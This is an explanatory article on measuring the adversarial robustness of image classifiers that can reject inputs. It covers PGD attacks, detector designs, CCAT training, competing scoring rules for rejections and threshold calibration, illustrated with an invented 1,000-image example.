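# Measuring the adversarial robustness of classifiers with a reject option

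## How a classifier that can reject inputs is attacked, and what can happen to each input

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier with a reject option can instead return "no answer", written ⊥. The idea is older than modern neural networks. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970. The usual purpose has changed little since then. When a wrong answer could have serious consequences, as in medical diagnosis, the doubtful cases can go to a person.

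The survey says a classifier may reject an input because it lies in a region where the model cannot tell the classes apart (ambiguity) or because it is unlike anything in the training data (novelty). It lists inputs deliberately built to mislead the classifier as one cause of novelty. Unlike other causes, such as a broken sensor, an attacker can adjust the input to get past the rejection rule, which matters a great deal for measurement.

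### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input that an adversary has designed to make a machine-learning system produce a wrong output. With images, the attacker usually starts from a clean input, meaning an unperturbed image, and changes it so slightly that a person still sees the same thing in it.

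A norm measures how slight a change to an input is. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and ℓ0 counts how many values differ. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make under a stated norm. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common choice is ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞, which lets each colour value move by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The same ε under ℓ2 would allow almost no change, so a budget is only meaningful when its norm is stated.

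Carlini and colleagues concede that this kind of budget matches real attackers poorly, since they don't have to keep their changes small in any norm. They defend it because it is precise, and because a model that fails against tiny bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too. However, a model that withstands tiny changes may still fail against realistic ones.

Standard robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the classifier gives the correct class under every perturbation within ε. A rejection counts as a failure. Random sampling is almost useless for checking every perturbation. Carlini and colleagues note that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. The evaluator has to search for failures instead.

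The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference attack. It needs a loss $L$, a number that is high when the classifier gives the true class $y$ little probability. The attack starts from a random point within the budget and computes how the loss would change with each pixel value. It then moves every value a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. If the step leaves the permitted region, the attack projects the image back to the nearest permitted point. Then it repeats:

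$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights, $S$ for the set of allowed perturbations and $\Pi$ for the projection. Since the search can get stuck, evaluators rerun it from other random starting points.

Mądry and colleagues also trained networks on the images that PGD produced, a method known as adversarial training. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. Six years later, *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) reported that the best adversarially trained models still had difficulty exceeding 67% on the same data. The paper presents the reject option as one way around this limit, since a classifier that can't classify an attacked image correctly might at least reject it instead of misclassifying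 it.

### Three ways to build a reject option

Every system that can reject inputs has a detector, the part that decides whether to reject. The detector can be as simple as a comparison with a threshold.

The classifier assigns a probability to each class, and the system rejects the input when the highest probability is below a confidence threshold. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses this rule and notes that a higher threshold leads to more rejections, so the error rate and the rejection rate have to be balanced against each other. Other measures of uncertainty can also be used. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) rejects inputs whose entropy exceeds a threshold. Entropy is high when the probability is spread evenly over the classes.

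*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) introduced CCAT, a training method meant to make attacked images easier to reject. The network learns to spread its probability more evenly across the classes the further an adversarial image lies from the clean one, with a uniform distribution as the target at the edge of the budget. Its confidence should then fall below the threshold on attacked images and stay above it on clean ones.

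**A separate detector** is a second model that inspects the input or the classifier's internal response to it. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small subnetwork to an intermediate layer of a trained classifier, froze the classifier, and trained the subnetwork to tell clean images from perturbed ones. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) use a whole second network. They start it as a copy of the classifier, train it further on adversarial images, and reject an input when it gives too little probability to the class the classifier chose.

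On CIFAR-10, their system rejected about 5.5% of clean images. When they ran PGD against the classifier and detector together, with ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞, about 57% of the adversarial images that had already fooled the classifier also got past the detector. This is not the attack's success rate on the whole test set. For an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 3.0, the figure was roughly 96%, but that budget allows perturbations with a greater ℓ2 length. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of only about 1.7.

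Some networks have **an extra class** that means "reject". Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, trained such a network so that the loss on an adversarial image is low when either the true class or the extra class has high probability. One of their loss functions is $-\log(p_y + p_a)$, where $p_y$ and $p_a$ are the probabilities of the true class and the extra "abstain" class. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022) also counts an attacked image as handled correctly if the network outputs the original class or the abstain class.

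Hendrickx and colleagues group rejectors a little differently, by what they share with the classifier. Their "integrated" rejector corresponds to the extra class, and their "dependent" rejector to the confidence threshold. A "separated" rejector uses nothing from the classifier and filters inputs before the classifier runs. Under this scheme, the detectors of Metzen and colleagues and of Vashagh and Razavi-Far are dependent, because both use the classifier's activations or its prediction.

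These distinctions affect how to write the attack more than what to measure. All three designs amount to a function that takes an image and returns a class or ⊥. The attacker's main target is an accepted error, which is an input that the system misclassifies and does not reject. The attack has to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time. An attack that targets only the classifier may end on images that the detector catches, which makes the system look stronger than it is.

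### What can happen to each of 1,000 images

An ordinary classifier is either right or wrong on each input, so one error rate is enough to measure its performance. If a classifier can also reject inputs, a useless system can get a perfect score on that measure. Laidlaw and Feizi describe two extremes. A system that rejects every input has an adversarial error of 0%, because it never accepts an input and misclassifies it, but its error on clean inputs is 100%, because it never gives an answer. A system that never rejects is an ordinary classifier, probably accurate on clean inputs but open to attack. Systems of practical interest lie between these extremes, and describing where a system falls takes at least two numbers.

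A classifier that rejects few clean inputs can still be made to reject many of them with small perturbations. Chen and colleagues tested CCAT on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. It rejected only 1.82% of the clean test images, but 99.30% of the test images could be made to trigger a rejection with a perturbation of at most 0.02, a twentieth of the budget. An attacker could therefore stop the system from answering on almost every image. When the system classifies the clean image correctly, a perturbation of this kind is a forced rejection.

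Robust accuracy also does not separate confident errors, which the rejection rule can accept, from errors that the rule would reject. Sournac and colleagues compared many adversarial training methods and found that several raised robust accuracy but worsened the ranking of inputs by uncertainty.

We can count all of this in a small invented example with 1,000 clean test images, a classifier with a detector, and a fixed budget ε.

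| Result on the clean image | Worst that an attacker can do within ε | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and correct | Nothing: the answer stays correct under every perturbation | 420 |
| Accepted and correct | Force a rejection, but never an accepted error | 200 |
| Accepted and correct | Cause an accepted error | 260 |
| Accepted and wrong | Already an accepted error without any attack | 70 |
| Rejected | Cause an accepted error | 30 |
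| Rejected | Never an accepted error | 20 |
| **Total** | | **1,000** |

The system accepts 950 of the 1,000 clean images, so its coverage (the share of inputs it accepts) is 95%. Of those 950 answers, 70 are wrong, so its selective risk (the error rate among accepted inputs) is about 7.4%.

Without the reject option, the classifier would have labeled 40 of the 50 rejected images correctly and 10 incorrectly, giving it 920 correct answers out of 1,000, an error rate of 8%. On clean data, the detector therefore loses 40 correct answers to avoid 10 wrong ones, and barely changes the error rate among the images it accepts. This seems like a poor trade, so any net benefit from the detector would have to come when the classifier is under attack.

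The first three rows divide the 880 images that the system gets right without an attack, according to what an attacker can do to them. For 420, the attacker can neither get the image rejected nor get a wrong label past the detector. For 260, some small change to the image produces a wrong label that the detector lets through. For the other 200, the attacker can get the image rejected but cannot get a wrong label past the detector. Rejection complicates the measurement because whether these 200 count as successes or failures for the defence depends on the scoring rule.

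The system rejects the 30 images in the fifth row when they are clean, but an attacker can alter each one slightly until the detector accepts it with a wrong label. An evaluation can miss such cases through its choice of starting images. Carlini and colleagues observe that papers differ on whether the classifier must label the starting image correctly, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far, for instance, attack only images that meet this condition. In the invented test set, that rule would leave out the 70 and at most 10 of the 30, since the plain classifier mislabels only 10 of the rejected images. A stricter rule, under which the system must also accept the clean image, would leave out all 30. With no such rule, an attacker can cause an accepted error on 260 + 70 + 30 = 360 images.

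Each image is counted under its worst possible outcome, and an accepted error ranks as worse than a rejection. The 260 images with accepted errors may therefore be open to forced rejection as well. They certainly are if the confidence threshold is above one half and the probabilities vary continuously with the image. The top label has to change somewhere on the straight line from the clean image to the misclassified one, and that whole line lies within the budget. Two classes tie at that point, so neither can have a probability above one half, and the system rejects. An attacker who wanted only rejections could then force one on 460 of the 880 images instead of 200.

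### The worst case and what an attack finds

The table shows what some perturbation within ε could do to the classifier's output on each image, whether or not anyone finds that perturbation. Carlini and colleagues point out that the worst case is often computable in principle, for example by trying every permitted perturbation, but usually intractable in practice. An evaluation therefore runs attacks and reports the results.

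If an attack produces an accepted error, the classifier is not robust at that image, and anyone can confirm this by running the perturbed image through it. If the attack finds no such error, either the classifier is robust at that point or the attack was too weak, as Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) explain in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. Vanishing gradients and other features of the network can stall the search, as can a badly chosen step size. To check for weak attacks, Zimmermann and colleagues altered each defence so that an adversarial example was guaranteed to exist, then ran the attack from the original evaluation. For 11 of the 13 published defences they examined, the original evaluation failed the check.

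PGD can also overestimate robustness. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on individual images, found that the final losses were close together, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also acknowledged that one can never be certain an attack has found the worst example. Their conjecture did not cover other kinds of search. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports a gap of over 22% between the robust accuracy measured with PGD and the lower one measured with a gradient-free attack on the same adversarially trained MNIST classifier.

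Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper bound on the true value for the images tested. Suppose that an attack on the invented system finds accepted errors for 210 of the 260 images and misses the other 50. The evaluator will then wrongly count those 50 in the first or second row. Likewise, if the attack misses a forced rejection, the evaluator will count that image among the 420 instead of the 200. To fill in the first three rows for a real system, the evaluator needs to search for an accepted error on each image and, if that search fails, for a rejection. A weak search of either kind can only make the system look better than it is.

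## Deciding whether a rejected attack counts as a success or a failure

Once the evaluator knows the worst outcome for each of the 1,000 invented images, they must still decide how much to penalize a rejection before they can compute a score. Published evaluations use different rules for this, and the invented system's error under the same attack can range from 36% to 58% depending on the rule.

Four of the rules assign each image a loss based on the worst outcome an attacker can cause within ε, then average the losses. In all four, the loss is 1 for an accepted error and 0 for an image that stays correct under every perturbation, so the rules differ only on images whose worst outcome is a rejection. The six rows of the earlier table therefore reduce to four groups, because the 260, 70 and 30 images that can end in an accepted error form a single group of 360.

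| Worst outcome within ε | Images | Standard robust error | Robust error with detection | Accepted errors only | Fixed cost c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 420 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct when clean, rejection under attack | 200 | 1 | 0 | 0 | c |
| Accepted error | 360 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejected when clean, never an accepted error | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | c |
| **Total charge** | **1,000** | **580** | **380** | **360** | **360 + 220c** |

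In the formulas below, $f(x)$ is the output of the whole system, either a class or ⊥, and $y$ is the true class. The set $B_\varepsilon(x)$ contains every input within the budget $\varepsilon$ of $x$, including $x$ itself. The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over test images.

### Four ways to charge for a rejection

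The strictest rule treats a rejection like any other wrong answer:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x') \neq y\}\right]$$

This is the standard robust error, which is one minus the standard robust accuracy. It is 58% for the invented system, since only 420 images stay correct throughout. The rule comes from work on classifiers that never reject, such as that of Mądry and colleagues. Chen and colleagues describe this approach as roughly equivalent to penalizing a rejection as much as a misclassification.

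If every rejection (⊥) counts as a failure, adding a detector to a classifier can never improve the score. Removing the detector replaces each ⊥ with a class label that might be right and leaves all other answers unchanged, so the error either falls or stays the same. The standard robust error is therefore a poor guide to whether a detector is worth having, unless a missing answer does as much harm as a wrong one.

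Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, treats the clean image differently from its perturbed copies. The system has to classify the clean image correctly, but it may either classify or reject each perturbed copy:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x) \neq y \ \text{ or } \ f(x') \notin \{y, \bot\}\}\right]$$

Tramèr calls this the robust risk with detection. It equals one minus the robust accuracy with detection, and is 38% for the invented system. The 200 images that an attack can get rejected but not misclassified now count as successes, while the 20 that the system rejects when clean still count as failures. Tramèr includes the condition on the clean image to exclude defences that reject everything. For a classifier that never rejects, the formula gives the standard robust error, so the same scale works for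 classifiers with and without a reject option.

The weakness of this rule is that rejecting the exact clean image counts as an error, but rejecting a copy in which one pixel differs by one grey level does not. Chen and colleagues point out that even an infinitesimal perturbation is enough for a rejection not to count as an error. A system that gave correct answers on the exact test images and rejected everything else would therefore have an error of zero, but it would be useless with a camera, which almost never records the same scene twice with identical pixel values.

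Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, count only accepted errors. Their method, later known as GAT (generative adversarial training), trains one detector for each class. The classifier proposes a class, and the detector for that class accepts or rejects the input. On a test set of attacked images, Yin and colleagues count those that are both misclassified and accepted. For a worst-case attack, the formula is:

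$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x') \notin \{y, \bot\}\}\right]$$

This gives 36% for the invented system. They argue that the system is right to reject any perturbed input, whether or not the classifier would have labelled it correctly.

Used alone, this rule gives an error of zero to a system that rejects everything, so Yin and colleagues also measure the share of clean images that the system accepts and classifies correctly (88% in the example). A report needs both numbers, because subtracting the error under attack from 100% no longer gives an accuracy. The difference between 36% and 38% comes from the 20 images that the system rejects when clean but that an attacker can't turn into accepted errors. This difference can't exceed the share of clean images that the system rejects, so the choice between these two rules matters little for a system that rejects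 few clean images.

The remaining rule puts a price on rejection. It goes back to Chow's work on classifiers that face no attacker, and Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020), in *ATRO*, apply it to attacked inputs. (The name stands for adversarial training with a rejection option.) An accepted error costs 1, a rejection costs $c$, and the attacker picks whichever perturbation costs the most:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} \left(\mathbf{1}\{f(x') \notin \{y, \bot\}\} + c\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x') = \bot\}\right)\right]$$

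At $c = 0.2$, five rejections count as much as one accepted error. The hypothetical system then has a total loss of 360 + 0.2 × 220 = 404, or 0.404 per image. The loss per image rises from 0.36 at $c = 0$ to 0.58 at $c = 1$.

Kato and colleagues work with two classes and restrict the rejection penalty $c$ to values between 0 and 1/2. A random guess between two classes has an expected loss of 1/2, so with any higher penalty the system would do better to guess than to reject. They also note that with $c = 0$ the system could reject everything. With ten classes, a random guess is wrong nine times in ten, so penalties well above 1/2 can still make sense. Chen and colleagues list ATRO among the studies that do not penalise rejecting a perturbed input. This seems to be a mistake, at least about the loss that ATRO minimises, which adds $c$ for every rejected input, clean or perturbed.

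Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani (2024), in *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification*, write the fixed-cost loss as $1 - c$ times the share of images open to an accepted error, plus $c$ times the share open to either an error or a rejection. For the invented system this gives 0.8 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.404, the same as before. The sum equals the loss that Kato and colleagues use, although Shah and colleagues introduce it as an upper bound on that loss. The two are equal because an image open to an accepted error falls in both shares and adds $(1 - c) + c = 1$ to the loss, while an image open only to rejection falls in the second share and adds $c$.

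Shah and colleagues study linear classifiers with two classes, but this equality holds for any classifier. The loss therefore changes linearly from the accepted-error rate at $c = 0$ to the standard robust error at $c = 1$. If an evaluator reports those two numbers, readers can calculate the loss for any value of $c$ in between.

### Accuracy among the accepted inputs

The fifth rule leaves rejected inputs out of the count altogether. If the attacker turns image $x_i$ into $x'_i$, the score is

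$$\frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{f(x'_i) = y_i\}}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{f(x'_i) \neq \bot\}}$$

Accuracy on accepted inputs, measured under attack, is the complement of selective risk. It seems a natural measure of how far to trust the answers the system gives. But the attacker influences the denominator, the number of accepted inputs, so the score depends on the attacker's goal.

Suppose that an attacker makes the invented system accept and misclassify as many images as possible and leaves the rest unchanged. The system rejects only the 20 images that it also rejects when clean. It accepts the other 980 and classifies 620 of them correctly, for a score of 63%. If the attacker also forces a rejection on each of the 200 images on which that is the only attack that works, the system accepts 780 images and classifies 420 correctly, for a score of 54%.

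When the confidence threshold is above one half, an attacker who only wants to stop the system from answering can force rejections on 460 of the 880 images that the system handles correctly when clean. If the 70 clean errors stay as they are, the system accepts 490 images and gets 420 right. Its score is 86%, higher than under either of the other attacks, although it answers on fewer than half of the images.

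Kato and colleagues' results show how easily this kind of figure can mislead. One of their CIFAR-10 experiments used SelectiveNet, which learns to classify and reject at the same time. Under an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 8/255, ordinary SelectiveNet had an error of 67.7% and rejected 49.3% of inputs. These add up to more than 100%, so the error must be measured on only part of the test set, presumably the accepted inputs. With ATRO training, the error was 46.8% and the rejection rate was 28.3%.

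If the error rates of 67.7% for ordinary SelectiveNet and 46.8% after ATRO training are shares of accepted inputs, the training hardly changed the number of accepted errors. Ordinary SelectiveNet accepted 50.7% of inputs, so its accepted errors were about 34% of all inputs. After ATRO training, it accepted 71.7%, and its accepted errors were again about 34% of all inputs. On this reading, the benefit of the training was that it replaced rejections with correct answers.

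### CCAT and its error measure

The dispute over whether to penalize rejection is easiest to follow through CCAT, a training method that makes a network less confident on attacked images so that they can be rejected with a confidence threshold. Stutz and colleagues designed it because adversarially trained networks tend to fail as soon as the attacker exceeds the training budget or switches to another norm. They hypothesize that this happens because adversarial training forces the network to be highly confident everywhere within the budget, and that low confidence is easier to extend beyond the budget than high confidence, which can't be extended in any meaningful way.

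Half of each training batch consists of clean images with their ordinary labels. For each image in the other half, an attack searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that gives the highest probability to any wrong class:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \max_{k \neq y}\ f_k(x + \delta)$$

Here $f_k$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$. The usual training attack lowers the probability of the true class. That can produce a wrong label with low confidence, which a threshold would reject, so an attack on CCAT has to raise the probability of one particular wrong class instead.

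The network then learns from the perturbed image with a softened label. For $K$ classes, the target is a mixture of the true label and the uniform distribution:

$$\tilde{y} = \lambda\,\text{onehot}(y) + (1 - \lambda)\,\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

The vector $\text{onehot}(y)$ puts probability 1 on the true class and 0 on the others. Stutz and colleagues set $\rho = 10$, which makes the target fall quickly as the perturbation grows. With ten classes, a perturbation of a tenth of the budget gives $\lambda = 0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, so the target for the true class is about 0.41. At half the budget, the target is barely above 0.10, the probability of a random guess. This steep drop was chosen to make the target almost flat well before the edge of the budget, so that the network is less likely to become confident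 again outside it.

Stutz and colleagues also prove that CCAT can preserve clean accuracy in a case where adversarial training cannot. In their example, two points with different labels are exactly ε apart. Adversarial training moves the first point onto the second but keeps the first point's label, which contradicts the second point's clean label. The best possible classifier under this training gets the more common point right and the other one wrong. CCAT gives the moved point a uniform target instead, so the clean label still determines the prediction and the classifier gets both clean points right.

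However, this doesn't make the two points robust, because an attacker can still move the first point onto the second. The two inputs are then identical, so the system must either accept both, which gives the attacker an accepted error, or reject both, including the clean second point.

To score CCAT, Stutz and colleagues define a confidence-thresholded robust test error. Write $\text{conf}(x)$ for the network's highest class probability, $\hat{y}(x)$ for the class that has it, and $\tau$ for the threshold:

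$$\text{RErr}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_n \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon,\ \text{conf}(x_n + \delta) \ge \tau} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}(x_n + \delta) \neq y_n\}}{\sum_n \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{\text{conf}(x_n + \delta) \ge \tau\}}$$

The numerator is the number of test images for which some perturbation within ε produces a wrong label with confidence of at least $\tau$. This includes accepted errors on clean images, because the perturbation can be zero. The denominator is the number for which some perturbation within ε produces any label, right or wrong, with confidence of at least $\tau$.

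The denominator counts every image with at least one version that the system accepts, even if the attacker can also force a rejection. It can therefore be larger than the number of attacked images that the system accepts. For the invented system, the numerator is 360, and the denominator is 980 plus any of the remaining 20 images that the system would accept under some perturbation. Forced rejections don't affect the score, which is between 36.0% and 36.7%, almost the same as the accepted-error rate.

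On MNIST, Stutz and colleagues compared CCAT with an adversarially trained network that could also reject low-confidence inputs. At ε = 0.3, the attack budget used in training, the error was 7.4% for CCAT and 1.7% for the other network. At ε = 0.4, which was larger than the training budget, the errors rose to 11.9% and 100%. Stutz and colleagues had fixed both rejection thresholds beforehand on clean images, so neither network could lower its error by rejecting nearly everything.

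### Whether rejecting an attacked input should cost anything

The argument for free rejection assumes that something safe happens when the classifier gives no answer. Chen and colleagues, who criticise free rejection, agree that abstaining in a self-driving car is often much safer than making an incorrect decision. They also accept that a large perturbation can make an image hard to classify, and that rejection may then be the best response available. On MNIST, for example, pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so an attacker with a budget of 0.4 can raise black to 0.4 and lower white to 0.6. It seems unreasonable to penalise a classifier for rejecting a digit drawn in two such similar greys.

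They object that the safe fallback also has drawbacks. If the car's classifier rejects a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign, the car may be unable to determine how to react, and a person may have to adjust the speed. An attacker who can trigger this at will can deny service. The objection is strongest for small perturbations, where the classifier could have given the right answer.

CCAT on MNIST is a test case for both arguments. It rejects few clean images, and Chen and colleagues measured a robust accuracy with detection of 75.50% at ε = 0.4. Stutz and colleagues had reported a better result, mainly because their attacks were weaker. The four other earlier defences that Chen and colleagues tested, including adversarial training with a confidence threshold, all scored 0% at this budget. An operator with a cheap and safe fallback would have had good reason to choose CCAT over any of them.

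However, perturbations of at most 0.02 (about 5 grey levels out of 255) are enough to force a rejection on 99.30% of the test images, so the classifier's standard robust accuracy is below 1%. Nearly all of the 75.50% consists of images on which an attacker can't get a wrong answer accepted but can easily prevent the classifier from answering.

The training target partly explains this. With the MNIST training budget of 0.3, the formula for $\lambda$ sets a target of about 0.55 for the true class at a perturbation of 0.02, compared with 1 for the clean image. Stutz and colleagues wanted confidence to fall quickly near the clean image, and they had no reason to slow the fall because their score ignores forced rejections. However, the figure of 99.30% is for deliberate perturbations. Random noise of the same size might trigger far fewer rejections, so the result is more relevant to sabotage than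 to accidental noise, such as dust on a lens.

Chen and colleagues propose a compromise that charges for rejections only near the clean image. For a chosen $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, an image counts as a failure if the attacker can cause an accepted error anywhere within ε or a rejection within $\alpha\varepsilon$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(\max_{x' \in B_{\alpha\varepsilon}(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x') = \bot\},\ \max_{x'' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x'') \notin \{y, \bot\}\}\right)\right]$$

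At $\alpha = 0$ the inner region contains only the clean image, and the formula gives the robust error with detection, which is 38% for the invented system. At $\alpha = 1$ it gives the standard robust error, 58%. Between these values, the error depends on the smallest perturbation that causes each of the 200 rejections. If 150 of them need no more than a tenth of the budget, the error at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 53%. For CCAT on MNIST at ε = 0.4, the error rises from 24.5% at $\alpha = 0$ to 99.4% at $\alpha = 0.05$, barely below the adversarially trained network's 100%.

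CCAT would do much better under a fixed penalty $c$ for each rejection. Its accepted-error rate at this budget is at most 24.5%, so with $c = 0.2$ its loss would be at most 0.8 × 0.245 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.396, against nearly 1 for the adversarially trained network. A fixed penalty treats a rejection after a change of 5 grey levels the same as one after a change of 100. Whether that is fair depends on why rejections are undesirable. The size of the perturbation is irrelevant if each rejection takes up the same amount of a reviewer's time, but it matters a great deal if the objection is that the system should have been able to answer.

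A defence can reject large perturbations without frequently rejecting tiny ones. Chen and colleagues built CPR (consistent prediction-based rejection) on top of an adversarially trained network. CPR runs a short PGD search around each input and rejects the input if the search ends on a different label. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, its error was 9.6% at $\alpha = 0$ and 9.7% at $\alpha = 0.05$. These figures come from CPR's designers and need independent confirmation, but they suggest that CCAT's frequent rejection of tiny perturbations is avoidable.

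### Which rule fits which deployment

How to score a rejection depends mostly on what the attacker gains from it. If someone alters a photograph to pass as another person at an automated gate and the system rejects it, the gate stays shut and the attack has failed. Rejecting unaltered photographs still harms honest users. Robust error with detection suits this case well because it counts rejections of clean inputs as errors, but not rejections of perturbed ones. The accepted-error rate would also work if the evaluator reports clean accuracy beside it.

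If a vehicle reads road signs and nobody is ready to take over, a missing answer may be as dangerous as a wrong one, so the standard robust error is the safer choice. If the vehicle can slow down or hand control to a driver, the compromise with $\alpha\varepsilon$ is more informative. The evaluator can set $\alpha\varepsilon$ to the largest perturbation the system should handle without help, and has to fix that value before seeing the results.

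A fixed cost suits systems that pass doubtful cases to a person, as in medical diagnosis. Here $c$ is the cost of a review divided by the cost of a wrong answer. But a fixed cost works less well when review capacity is limited, because it counts the five-hundredth rejection the same as the first. In the invented system, the 460 forced rejections and the 50 on clean images could send 510 of the 1,000 images to reviewers. A department with staff to review 100 would leave most of those unread. The evaluator of such a system also needs to know how many rejections an attacker can cause in total. Measuring this requires an attack designed to cause rejections even on images where it could have caused an error.

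Accuracy among accepted inputs is useful to someone who sees only the system's answers and wants to know how often they are correct. It is a poor main score because an attack that makes the system reject most inputs can raise it. Anyone who reports it should also state the attacker's aim and the coverage (the fraction of inputs accepted) under the same attack.

Most research papers aren't written for a single deployment, so they can leave the choice to readers by reporting the accepted-error rate, the robust error with detection and the standard robust error at the same ε. For the invented system, these are 36%, 38% and 58%. The first and last also give the loss for any fixed rejection penalty. Most of the extra work is in measuring the standard robust error, which also requires the search for forced rejections.

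## Setting the rejection threshold and reporting rejections of clean inputs

The invented system rejects 50 of its 1,000 clean images, and all of its scores depend on that number. A stricter threshold would reject more clean images but also catch more attacks. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *A Few Large Shifts*, using a detector that looks for signs of abrupt change in an input's representation between a few consecutive layers of the network. They attacked the classifier and detector together on CIFAR-10, starting from images that the classifier got right. The system rejected or correctly classified 33.7% of the attacked images when the threshold was set to reject 5% of clean images, and 80.8% when it was set to reject 50%.

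A robustness figure is hard to interpret without the clean rejection rate, the share of clean inputs that the system rejects. An evaluator who can change the threshold after seeing the attack results can get almost any robustness figure.

### Calibrating on clean images

Suppose the detector gives each input a suspicion score and rejects inputs that score above a threshold $\tau$. (For a system that rejects low-confidence inputs, the score can be one minus the highest class probability.) The evaluator chooses a tolerated clean rejection rate $\alpha$ and sets aside some clean images used in neither training nor the final test. The evaluator then sets $\tau$ so that about a fraction $\alpha$ of these images score above it, and fixes $\tau$ before starting the attack.

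Yun and colleagues give an exact version of this rule. Sort the $n$ held-out scores from lowest to highest and use the $k$-th as the threshold:

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil, \qquad \tau_\alpha = S_{(k)}$$

With 1,000 held-out images and a target of 1%, $k$ is 991, so nine of them score above the threshold. If a new clean image comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. Ten of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of rejection is 10/1,001, just under 1%. A 1% target requires at least 99 held-out images, because with fewer, $k$ is larger than $n$.

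The held-out images can come from the test set or the training set of a standard dataset. Stutz and colleagues reserve the last 1,000 of the 10,000 test images for the threshold, measure clean error on the other 9,000, and attack the first 1,000. Chen and colleagues copy this split. Vashagh and Razavi-Far instead hold out 15% of the training set and train neither of their networks on it. Networks tend to be more confident on images they trained on, so a threshold set on those images would be too strict and the system would reject more new images than intended.

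Some detectors need additional clean data to construct their score before the threshold can be calibrated. Yun and colleagues use one set of images to train the detector's auxiliary parts, another to put its two component scores on a common scale, and a third to set the threshold. They fix the score before applying it to the third set. If a developer later retrains the classifier or adjusts the score, the old threshold no longer has a known rejection rate and must be recalibrated.

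Some detectors have no numerical threshold to adjust. For CPR, which searches around each image for a different label, Chen and colleagues tuned the search radius instead. A radius of 0.1 rejected about 1% of correctly classified clean images on MNIST, and a radius of 0.0055 rejected about 5% on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). A network with a built-in reject option may be harder to adjust. Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015) point out in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* that such classifiers need retraining to reach a different rejection rate. In that case it is easier to measure the network's existing rate and set the thresholds of the competing defences to match.

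### Which images the rate counts

The invented system's clean rejection rate is 5.0% or 4.3%, depending on the denominator. Its clean accuracy has two values as well.

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate, all clean images | 50 / 1,000 | 5.0% |
| Rejection rate, clean images the classifier gets right | 40 / 920 | 4.3% |
| Rejection rate, clean images the classifier gets wrong | 10 / 80 | 12.5% |
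| Clean accuracy, rejections counted as errors | 880 / 1,000 | 88.0% |
| Clean accuracy among accepted images | 880 / 950 | 92.6% |
| Clean accuracy without the detector | 920 / 1,000 | 92.0% |

Stutz et al. and Chen et al. both set their thresholds using only the images that the classifier gets right. Chen et al. argue that rejecting an image the classifier would have misclassified is reasonable, so they don't count these rejections toward the limit. This is a sensible way to measure lost correct answers, but someone has to handle all the rejected images, and the overall rejection rate can be much higher than the stated one.

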